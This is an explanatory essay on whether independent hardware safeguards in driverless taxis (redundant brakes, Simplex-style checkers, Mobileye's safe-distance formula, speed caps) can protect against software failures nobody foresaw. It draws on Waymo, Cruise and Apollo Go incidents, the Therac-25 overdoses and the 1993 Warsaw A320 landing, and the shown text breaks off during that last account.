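# Driverless cars and physical fail-safes: can hardware safeguards cover failures nobody foresaw?

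## What can go wrong in a driverless car, and what a fail-safe is

A driverless car does all its own driving, with nobody in the driver's seat. Companies in the United States, China and the Gulf run such cars as taxis. Their makers build in physical safeguards: duplicate brakes and steering, emergency braking that works independently of the main driving software, and an automatic stop for when the car cannot carry on. Public roads present more situations than any engineer could write down, so nobody can list every way the driving software may fail. Can the physical safeguards make such a list unnecessary?

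Some people argue that hardware safeguards can cover failures nobody foresaw, because independent hardware limits the harm whatever the software does. Critics hold that a safeguard covers only the hazards its designers specified. Others would set the design argument aside and settle the question by comparing how often driverless cars and human drivers crash on similar roads.

### From sensors to brakes

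An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within stated limits, with no human driver needed. It has the same basic structure as any other electronic control in a car, which Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes as at least a sensor to measure, a controller to compute a command, and an actuator (a motor, pump or valve) to carry it out. An airbag does this with a handful of parts, but a driverless car's controller has to turn raw measurements of a street into a choice of where to go next. Engineers usually divide that work into stages.

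The chain begins with the sensors. Cameras record colour and shape, which the car needs to read traffic lights and signs. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them, even in fog and darkness. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, put five lidars, six radars and 29 cameras on its fifth-generation car, according to International Business Times' *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025).

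Perception software turns these measurements into a description of the scene, which might include a cyclist of a certain width and speed, a kerb and a red light. Much of this software consists of neural networks, which engineers train on many labelled examples instead of writing out rules. Prediction software then estimates where each moving thing may go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning software picks a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted paths, obey traffic law and move the car towards its destination. A control program converts the chosen path into steering angle, brake pressure and motor torque, and the cycle repeats several times a second. Some newer designs use one large network for several of these jobs, but treating them separately still helps in describing what went wrong.

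An error early in the chain carries through to the later stages. Suppose perception labels a pedestrian at the kerb as a signpost. Signposts do not move, so prediction includes no path for her into the road, and planning leaves no room for her. The brakes work, but they are not applied because the plan does not call for braking. A second set of brakes would not help, because it would follow the same plan.

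### Driver assistance, driverless operation and operating limits

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the grades turn on how much remains for a human to do. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when something goes wrong. This is driver assistance, however capable the software, and the person at the wheel is the main safeguard. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within its limits and must also cope with its own failures. (Level 3 lies between: the driver may look away but has to respond to a request to take over. Level 5 would work everywhere, and no such system exists.)

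Tesla's two taxi services differ in how far they can rely on a human as a fallback. Its Model Y taxis in Texas and Florida keep the ordinary controls, and some carry a backup driver, according to International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*. The newer Cybercab has no steering wheel, accelerator pedal or mirrors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026), so nobody inside could steer it out of trouble.

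A Level 4 system is always limited to the roads, speeds, weather and times for which it is approved, which the industry calls its "operational design domain". Companies and regulators can change these limits quickly. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides the same day in all five markets that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and that a day later another moved to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Rides on city streets continued in cars with the same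 sensors and brakes.

A limit of this kind protects people even if nobody knows why the software fails. It also prevents the most violent crashes. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, made this point about severity when freeway service began. A car's energy of motion grows with the square of its speed, so at 65 miles per hour it carries nearly seven times as much as at 25. But some limits work only if the car can detect that it has reached them. A map can show the boundary of a freeway but not a row of cones that a road crew set out an hour ago. If the perception software misses the cones, nothing else in the driving software will register that the car has left its limits.

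### What engineers mean by a fail-safe

The brake on a lift is fail-safe, which means that it goes to a safe condition when a fault occurs. Strong springs press the brake shoes against a drum, and an electromagnet holds them off only while current flows. If the current stops for any reason, such as a blown fuse, a flooded basement or wiring chewed by rats, the springs close the brake. The designer had to identify one harm, uncontrolled movement of the cabin, and one safe condition, a stationary cabin, but did not have to foresee everything that could cut the current.

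The lift's doors have an interlock, a device that physically prevents an action unless a stated condition is met. Each door lock has an electrical contact in the motor's supply circuit, so the motor gets no power while a door is open, whatever the control program commands.

Railway signals use the same principle as the lift brake, and they also show its limits. A small current runs through the rails of a section of track and holds a relay closed, which lets the signal show green. A train's wheels short-circuit the current, so the relay opens and the signal turns red. A dead battery has the same effect, and a snapped rail usually does too. But a film of crushed leaves on the rails can insulate the wheels. The current then keeps flowing and the signal stays green over an occupied track, even though nothing in the circuit has broken.

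Lifts and trains have an advantage over cars because standing still is nearly always safe for them and they can brake without steering. Schildbach points out that traditional car electronics had a similar advantage, since a function such as stability control could switch itself off when it developed a fault, and the driver could carry on with the steering wheel and pedals. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its steering and brakes must be fail-operational, which means they keep working after a fault at least long enough for the car to reach a safe condition. At 65 miles per hour, braking gently at three metres per second squared, the car needs about ten seconds and 140 metres to stop, and it must be steered throughout. When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a stopped state that engineers call the minimal risk condition, although the remaining risk depends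 on where the car stops.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The car industry long left problems like the leaves on the railway line out of its main safety standard. ISO 26262, which appeared in 2011, deals with faults. A fault is a part or program that does not do what its specification says, such as a broken wire to a wheel-speed sensor that leaves the reading at zero while the car is moving. Schildbach stresses that the standard defines a malfunction as a departure from the design's intent and does not address whether the intended behaviour is itself safe.

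ISO 21448 covers that second matter, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Its subject is the functional insufficiency: a system that works as specified but is not good enough for the situation it meets. A camera may satisfy every line of its specification and still lose the colour of a traffic light when the low sun stands behind it. Replacing the camera with an identical one would not help, and neither would carrying a spare. (ISO 21448 also sorts driving situations into four areas, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.)

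ISO 26262 sets out a procedure for scoring the hazards that faults can cause. Engineers first list possible malfunctions, drawing on brainstorming, failure analysis and experience in the field. They then grade exposure, severity and controllability for each malfunction in the driving situations where it could hurt someone. Exposure, or how common the situation is, runs from E0 to E4. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Controllability, the ability of an average driver to avoid the harm, runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means difficult or impossible. If no grade is zero, they add the three digits. A sum of 10 puts the hazard in the strictest class, ASIL D (for "automotive safety integrity level"). Sums of 9, 8 and 7 give classes C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

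Suppose power steering fails on a busy road, a hazard rated E4 for exposure and S3 for severity. Most drivers could still control the car by pulling harder on the wheel, so controllability is C2 and the sum is 9. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the sum rises to 10, although nothing about the steering has changed. Schildbach expects the same shift for automated vehicles in general, because their passengers may be blind, disabled or unable to drive.

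Hardware suits this treatment because parts fail at random and at rates that engineers can estimate. The target for the strictest class is ten failures in a billion hours of operation. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it is present from the first day in every car that runs the same version, and goes unnoticed until some situation triggers it.

The procedure's first step, writing the list, is the difficult one. Schildbach warns that the requirements for an automated vehicle multiply with every combination of road, weather, animal, other driver and equipment failure, and may become infinite. His partial remedy is to restrict the vehicle to specific, well-defined environments, which keeps the list short enough to write.

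### Five kinds of failure

Failures of driverless cars fall into five kinds, according to where the trouble starts:

- *Broken component*: a connector in the brake wiring might corrode, so that a brake pump loses power.
- *Misperception*: the software might classify a dark trailer across the road as open roadway.
- *Wrong prediction or plan*: the software might project a cyclist straight ahead just as she swerves round an opening car door.
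- *Misread rule or context*: Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several had passed school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* recounts.
- *Failure of the whole fleet or its infrastructure*: at least 100 Apollo Go taxis, which belong to the Chinese company Baidu, halted on the roads of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, according to Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic*.

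ISO 26262 and duplicate hardware mainly address broken components. Misperceptions, wrong plans and misread contexts are mostly functional insufficiencies, but any of them counts as a fault if a programming error caused it.

Real incidents are harder to sort than invented ones. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* mentions a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles over software that led some of them into standing water. The repair would depend on whether the perception system missed the water, misjudged its depth, or detected it correctly but the planner gave it too little weight, and an outsider cannot tell from these reports which of these happened.

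It is similarly unclear whether Waymo's cars failed to detect work zones or failed to understand them. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, which suggests misperception. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify all the aspects of a roadway but often cannot understand how they fit together. On his account, the software may well have detected cones, signs and flashing lights without recognising that together they meant the road was closed. Either way, the hazard was known by the autumn, since the DMV noted that the November incursions came after Waymo had made corrections for similar incidents in May.

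Baron reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the passing of a stopped school bus an "edge case", meaning a rare situation at the margin of what the system can handle. The label is generous, because American children board school buses every weekday in term and traffic law spells out what other drivers must do. Software can handle a situation poorly even when it is ordinary for people.

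Fleet failures differ from the other four kinds because they may start outside the car. Police in Wuhan cited only a "system failure". A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), blames a lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which made every affected car stop where it was, as programmed. Baidu had not published the cause by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) appeared, so the explanation remains unconfirmed. If it is right, each car behaved as designed, and the harm came from so many cars stopping at once.

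### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo runs roughly 4,000 cars, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Stumpf also cites a report from unnamed sources that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. WFTV cites a figure of 13 service areas, while Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives 15 metropolitan areas. In March the company claimed 500,000 paid rides a week across ten American cities, a figure that Liberal.gr's *Waymo* repeated.

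California's figures are more reliable because the state's regulator collects them. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, nearly half with no rider aboard. At that volume, a failure that occurs once every million miles would happen about 33 times a quarter in California alone.

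Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. Texas had 45 registered Cybercabs when Tesla launched the car in Austin in September. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, immediately opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car. Amazon's Zoox has a federal exemption that lets it charge for rides in Las Vegas in cars without driver's controls.

Apollo Go is the large service outside the United States. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reports that the service had a "footprint" of 30 cities and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the quarter. The footprint includes places where Apollo Go is only testing, such as London, where the cars have safety operators on board, according to a July announcement by Baidu (2026). According to the same announcement, Apollo Go provided 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first three months of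 the year, or about 250,000 a week. The Wuhan stoppage happened on the last day of that period. Wuhan had been Apollo Go's largest deployment, with more than 1,000 driverless cars. FintecDaily reports that service there resumed in August, but only in outlying districts, away from the crowded centre.

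## The case for independent hardware safeguards

A lift brake works for every kind of power failure because it responds only to the loss of current. People who favour independent hardware want driverless cars to have safeguards of the same type. They argue that any failure of the driving software can hurt people only by giving the car the wrong speed, the wrong direction or too little distance from something else. A separate device that limits one of those quantities, and takes no instructions from the driving software, would give the same protection whether the trouble began with a corroded connector, a programming mistake or a pedestrian labelled as a signpost. Designers would then need only a short list of quantities to limit, rather than a list of software failures.

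The best-known evidence for this argument comes from a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what went wrong from lawsuits and government records. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped build the Therac-20 around a design that could run without a computer. The Therac-20 kept its mechanical interlocks and had separate circuits to monitor the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and decided not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards.

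AECL installed eleven of the new machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six massive overdoses.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned to the command line within eight seconds, while the software was still setting the machine's magnets, and a flaw kept the software from registering the change. One routine had set up the beam for X-rays while another positioned the turntable for electrons, and the screen displayed the corrected prescription. When the operator started the treatment, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading far below the prescribed dose, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500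 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, another patient received a fatal dose after the same sequence of keystrokes.

Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, heard about the fault and looked for it in his centre's Therac-20, which shared some software routines with the Therac-25. Students trained on this machine, and whenever a new class started, it blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. Borger found that the blown fuses coincided with certain ways of editing the prescription, and he traced them to the same programming error that had caused the deaths in Tyler. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

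The Therac-20 and Therac-25 come close to a controlled comparison, since they shared a software error and only the Therac-20 had independent hardware to block its effect. The Therac-20's circuits did this even though the engineers who designed them did not know about the error.

The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. Before each treatment, the program ran a set-up routine hundreds of times, adding one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. But the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button during one of those passes. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86.

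AECL had by then designed, but not yet installed, several changes in response to the Tyler accidents, including a circuit that would shut off the beam, independently of the software, after a single pulse of excessive radiation. According to an internal report by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes would have prevented the Yakima overdose as well. If he was right, hardware designed in response to one software fault would have stopped another that nobody had yet found. AECL had a poor record with such assurances. After an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario, it had altered a switch and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. But the reasoning in this case is easy to follow, because the circuit responded to radiation and both faults produced far too much of it.

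The FDA came to rely on the same reasoning. Edward Miller, an FDA official, wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new hardware and software protection would prevent catastrophic results. Leveson and Turner likewise advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, because "there will always be another bug". Besides the missing interlocks, they blame poor programming practice, unrealistic estimates of risk and managers who failed to follow up reports of injuries.

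The accidents also show that a limiting device has to suit the accident it is meant to stop. The Therac-25 already had a shut-off for excessive radiation, but it required three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds, and by then the patient had received the overdose. The radiation was also so dense that it saturated the chambers measuring the dose, so the operator in Tyler got a low reading.

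An overdose is the most obvious harm a radiotherapy machine can do, and AECL had certainly considered it. But it had missed the ways the software could cause one. The Therac-25 is therefore strong evidence that hardware can protect against an *unforeseen cause*, meaning an unexpected route to a harm that designers had already listed.

### Protection against what engineers do not know

Engineers guarded against unknown causes long before they had computers. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) explains the practice with a distinction from decision theory. People decide under risk when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as in roulette, and under uncertainty when they do not know the probabilities or cannot even list the outcomes.

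Engineers who apply a safety factor of two design a bridge to carry twice the greatest load they expect. The extra strength allows for heavier traffic and weaker steel than they planned for, and they can partly measure how much those vary. It also allows for design errors and undiscovered ways of failing, whose probabilities they can't measure.

Hansson also imagines a ship that, by the analysts' figures, is almost certain never to sink, so lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the figures may be wrong and no calculation can correct for its own possible errors. AECL made a calculation of this kind in 1983, putting the probability that the Therac-25's computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. The company gave no reason for the number and left programming errors out of the analysis.

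*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the engineering literature into four groups. Inherently safe design removes or reduces a hazard, as when a taxi service stays off fast roads. Safety reserves are margins beyond the expected need, such as a longer gap to the car in front than the braking calculation requires. Safe fail covers designs in which a part can break without disabling the whole, or the whole can fail without hurting anyone. Procedural safeguards are things people do, such as inspecting brakes or training the staff who advise a stranded car. Independent hardware can provide any of the first three kinds of protection, and each can help against a failure nobody has described.

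Hardware safeguards are not all equally reliable. Lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish passive safeguards, which protect by being present, from active ones, which must detect a dangerous condition and correct it. A motor too weak to push a car above 25 miles per hour is passive. Emergency braking is active, so it depends on a sensor, a decision and a working brake. Passive protection relies on physical principles and is more dependable, but it restricts the design more, and sometimes engineers cannot build it. A taxi with such a motor, for example, could not serve an airport by motorway.

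Active safeguards sometimes fail when they are needed. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) notes that protection systems that cut the power when a machine runs too fast have only a certain probability of working on demand. But even an imperfect device can greatly reduce the danger. Suppose that driving software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and that a separate emergency brake misses one such error in a hundred. An error then gets past both once in a million hours. That figure is right only if the two fail independently. If both rely on one camera and low sun blinds it, they fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

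### What driverless cars duplicate

Waymo's safety report, first published in 2017, describes the backups in its cars. A second computer runs in the background and can stop the car if the main one fails. Either of the car's two braking systems can stop it alone, and the steering has two motors with separate controllers and power supplies. Independent power sources feed the critical driving systems. Two sets of motion sensors track the car's movement along the road and check each other. A separate collision-avoidance system scans the road ahead and behind, and can slow or stop the car if the main system does not react to an obstacle.

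Like the second set of brakes, the second computer doesn't protect against a bad plan, because a computer that carries out a bad plan correctly has no fault to detect. Only the collision-avoidance system acts on errors in the driving software itself, so the argument about unforeseen failures depends mainly on that system. It also has to be switched on. On the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber had disabled the factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

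Using two independent parts can also lower the reliability required of each. Under ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults, a component normally takes on the strictest safety class of any requirement it serves. Schildbach explains that engineers may assign lower classes if two components can each meet the requirement alone and are sufficiently independent. Two moderately reliable brake controllers can therefore replace one extremely reliable controller.

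How much spare equipment a car needs depends on what it must do after something breaks. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, examined this with a computer model of a hypothetical Level 4 car. The car has 18 elements: eight sensors, two computers, two networks, two power supplies, and four actuators for steering and braking. They simulated a range of faults and six conditions, including night, rain and fog.

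The model gives each type of sensor a score for each task, and bad weather lowers that score. For measuring how fast something is approaching, radar drops from 1.00 in clear weather to 0.90 in fog, lidar from 0.55 to 0.33, and a camera from 0.40 to 0.18. The model combines scores so that each extra sensor closes part of the remaining gap to 1.00. One camera and one lidar, both with a full view of the road ahead, would therefore score 1 − (0.82 × 0.67), or 0.45, in fog, which is half the score of a single radar.

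Ferreira and Fallahi first required that, after most faults, the car keep driving in a reduced way with at least 70 per cent of its original perception performance. The design passed every test of the car as a whole, but when they tested the front, rear, left and right separately, it failed six times. It did worst at measuring the relative speed of objects ahead in fog after the radars had failed. Many sensors still worked, but too few of them could measure relative speed in that direction.

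They then let the car respond to some sensing faults by stopping, which requires only 50 per cent of the original perception performance. The car could either drive on or stop for each of five faults (failed cameras, failed lidars, failed radars, misalignment and dirt), which gave 32 combinations. The unchanged design passed only in the four combinations that let the car stop for all camera, lidar and radar failures.

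The choice of response also affected how much each sensor mattered. When Ferreira and Fallahi removed sensors one at a time from the car that had to drive on, they counted 292 additional directional failures, compared with 73 when the car could stop for all five faults. Even so, the rear camera was the only one of the 18 elements they could remove without failing a test, and only in two of the four successful combinations. Parts that seem redundant in normal driving may therefore be necessary after a fault.

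All these scores and thresholds are assumptions that Ferreira and Fallahi chose to demonstrate their method, so the results are not evidence about any real car. They do show that an automatic stop can replace a good deal of hardware. The model leaves out the drawbacks of relying on stops, including towing and idle vehicles, and does not examine whether the car stops in a safe place. It also tests only faults that its designers had listed, so a car could pass every test and still drive into a flooded street with all its sensors working.

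### A simple controller behind a complex one

Duplication does even less for software than for hardware. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, and having independent teams each write a version may not help much either. Schildbach cites research in which such teams tended to make the same errors. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, instead recommends his Simplex design, which pairs a complicated program with a simple one that does less.

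The complex controller performs well, but nobody can verify it completely, so the design adds a simple controller that performs crudely but is small enough for engineers to prove how it will behave. A switching rule determines which one controls the machine. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated flight controls with a secondary controller based on the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747. In a driverless car, the complex controller would be the whole chain from perception to planning, and the simple one might only brake and hold the lane.

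Engineers calculate the recoverable set, which is the set of states from which the simple controller can always prevent the harm. Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle and the simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), that is 400 ÷ 8, or 50 metres, so any state with at least 50 metres of clear road at that speed is in the recoverable set. At 10 metres per second, 12.5 metres is enough.

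The switching rule runs many times a second. Each time, it predicts the state the car would be in at the next check if it followed the complex controller's proposed command. If that state is still recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately, while the car can still recover. Suppose the checks come every tenth of a second and the complex controller proposes to hold 20 metres per second. With 55 metres left, the car would have 53 at the next check, so it may continue. With 51 metres left, it would have 49, which is too few, so the simple controller brakes now and stops the car with a metre to spare.

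This calculation does not depend on how the complex controller works. The car will still stop even if the controller is a neural network that no one can interpret or contains an error that no one has found. The argument for independent hardware is strongest here, because the protection can be proved without listing possible software failures.

This kind of safeguard, called a checker, is a simple, separate system that can overrule the main driving software when a limit is about to be broken. It is usually a small program, and it benefits from having its own hardware. Schildbach explains that if programs share a computer, ISO 26262 generally requires all of them to meet the strictest safety class that applies to any of them. Engineers can avoid this by showing that the programs cannot interfere with each other's memory or timing, but he considers that hard to show in automated vehicles because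 they tend to centralise their computing.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of such designs. A supervisor adjusts the main controller's commands to keep the car within a set of safe states. From every state in the set, at least one available action leads to another state in the set, so the car always has a safe option.

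The set changes with the circumstances. If a parked van hides part of a crossing, the set shrinks, because somebody may walk out from behind it. If the road becomes slippery, the same braking command leads to a different state. Zheng and colleagues point out that this kind of supervisor has to know, or reliably infer, which circumstances apply. They call the events it handles "known unknowns", because designers know what form the events will take but not when they will happen. They also find that researchers usually offer formal guarantees for physical hazards, but rely on testing when the system has to interpret a scene or handle something unlike its training data. A checker's proof therefore holds for any error in the main software, but only in the kinds of situation that the checker's own model includes.

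### A safe distance to the car in front

In traffic, the thing ahead is usually moving and needs some distance to stop as well. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye, worked out how much room this leaves in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They call their approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For one car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe distance *d* is:

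d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − w² / (2c)

Here *v* is the speed of the following car and *w* is the speed of the car in front. The following car takes *t* seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the car in front brakes at no more than *c*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The following car takes half a second to respond, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until then, and brakes at 4. The car in front brakes at 8. During the response time, the following car covers 10 metres, plus 0.25 metres from accelerating. It then needs 441 ÷ 8, or 55.1 metres, to stop from 21 metres per second. The car in front stops in 400 ÷ 16, or 25 metres. The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. At 20 metres per second, that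 is a gap of about two seconds, which driving instructors commonly recommend.

A checker can compare this distance with the actual gap. If the gap becomes too small, the car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. In the worst case the formula allows, it stops just behind the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors add similar rules for sideways distance, cutting in, giving way and driving past places where someone may be hidden. They argue that there would be no collisions if all road users followed the rules. A car that follows them can still be hit by someone who does not, but it will not have caused the crash.

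The formula is exact, but its inputs are assumptions. The following table shows how the 40 metres changes when each input is varied on its own.

| Change in the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 40 metres |
| The following car takes 1 second to respond | 57 metres |
| Worn tyres limit its braking to 3 metres per second squared | 59 metres |
| The car in front hits a lorry and stops dead | 65 metres |

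Engineers have to decide how bad a case to plan for, and the guarantee does not cover anything worse. If they assumed the worst for every value, the car would leave a gap so long that other drivers would keep moving into it.

Some of these assumptions leave room for error. In the last row, for instance, the car behind can still avoid a crash from 40 metres if its brakes can deliver 8 metres per second squared. The assumption about measurement leaves much less, because the checker needs the gap and both speeds. Engineers can allow for small errors with a margin, but if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead, there is no gap to compare with the formula. If the checker takes its data on the road from the main perception software, it is independent of errors in planning but not in perception.

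### Speed caps

A speed cap does not depend on detecting other road users. The car's motor controller can cut the power at a set speed using only the measured wheel speed, and engineers can keep that function separate from the driving software. In Möller and Hansson's terms, this is inherently safe design because it reduces the hazard itself. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so slowing a two-tonne car from 20 metres per second to 10 cuts it from 400 kilojoules to 100.

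Late braking is also more effective at lower speeds. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 11.25 metres ahead of a car that responds in half a second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second (22 miles per hour), the car just stops in time. At 14 metres per second (31 miles per hour), it travels 7 metres before it begins to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 11 metres per second, which is faster than the slower car was going before it braked.

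A speed cap also makes the other safeguards less sensitive to wrong assumptions. With both cars at 10 metres per second, the safe distance in the earlier example falls from 40 metres to 14. If the car in front stops instantly, the following car needs 6 metres more than it has, compared with 25 metres more at the higher speed.

Some makers have built vehicles around this principle. American rules recognise a class of low-speed vehicle that cannot exceed 25 miles per hour, and in 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration let the company Nuro deploy a driverless delivery vehicle in that class. It carried no people, so nobody inside could be hurt. The speed cap is a bigger drawback for a taxi company because it makes the cars less useful. A car doing 25 miles per hour is also a danger on a road where everyone else drives at 45.

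The protection is also incomplete. A two-tonne car can still kill a pedestrian at 10 metres per second, and even at walking pace it can crush someone who has fallen under its wheels.

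## The case that safeguards cover only the hazards someone specified

Critics of the hardware argument start from the fact that somebody has to decide that speed is dangerous and pick a number before engineers can fit a speed cap. For an interlock or any similar device, a designer chooses what quantity to measure, what condition to compare it with, and what action to block or trigger, all with a particular harm in mind.

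Such a device responds whenever the quantity leaves its permitted range, so it can prevent a listed harm even when nobody foresaw the cause, as the Therac-20's circuits did. It does nothing about a danger that doesn't push the quantity out of range, so it cannot protect against an *unforeseen hazard*, meaning a kind of harm or dangerous situation that the designers had not listed.

A safeguard also measures only a sign of the danger, and that sign can be misleading. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car-hire company in coastal Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as a car does when a thief tows it away. Cars on a ferry also move with their engines off, so the devices worked correctly but disabled the hire cars during the crossing. The ferries stood idle until tow trucks had removed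 the cars.

### A misjudged bus and a fallen cable

In March 2023 a driverless car owned by Cruise, then General Motors' taxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise's software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the back of the bus would be, and had rejected the lidar data that showed its correct position. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), discusses the crash in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*.

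The cause was obscure, but anyone listing possible harms would include hitting the vehicle in front. A separate brake that used the lidar's distance readings directly, without the software's assumptions about buses, would have had the information it needed to stop the car.

Cummings also reports that Cruise cars drove through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines. A car with every safeguard described so far could carry its passengers onto a live cable at 10 miles per hour without breaking any of its limits. Its speed would be below the cap, the gap to the next vehicle would be long, and the brakes and steering would work. The cable would lie flat and be a few centimetres thick, and cars often drive over objects of that height. Cruise's engineers may have listed fallen cables as a hazard, but limits on speed and distance would not have covered them.

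The line between the two kinds of failure depends on how broadly designers describe a harm. If they write "someone gets hurt", everything that can go wrong is just another cause of a listed harm. But no sensor can measure whether someone is about to get hurt. Designers who want a condition that a simple device can test have to accept a narrower one, such as a gap of less than 40 metres to the vehicle ahead, which leaves out the cable.

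### The landing at Warsaw

An interlock can also cause an accident or contribute to one. After touchdown, an airliner slows with spoilers, panels that rise from the wing to cut its lift, and with thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Reversers are dangerous in the air, so the Airbus A320 had a lock that kept both from deploying until the aircraft was on the ground.

The aircraft's computers used the landing gear to infer whether the plane was on the ground. The spoilers would extend if each main leg carried at least 6,300 kilograms, enough to compress its shock absorber, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes these conditions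 and reconstructs how they delayed the braking of Lufthansa flight 2904.

The flight arrived from Frankfurt on 14 September 1993 with 70 people aboard, while a storm front was crossing the airport. Other crews had reported windshear (an abrupt change of wind), so the pilots added 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual allowed. They also banked right to counter a crosswind, although by then most of the wind was behind them. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the flooded 2,800-metre runway. The pilots felt the bump and believed the aircraft had landed.

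The left leg did not take enough weight for another nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the runway. Until then the spoilers stayed flat and the wing kept carrying much of the load. The lock would not release the spoilers until there was enough weight on the wheels, even though spoilers help to put it there. The alternative condition did not help either, which Leveson and Thomas attribute partly to the wheels' sliding on the water. The pilots set the reversers to full about four seconds after the first touch, but nothing happened, and they could not override the lock. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition, began to work about four seconds after the left wheels came down.

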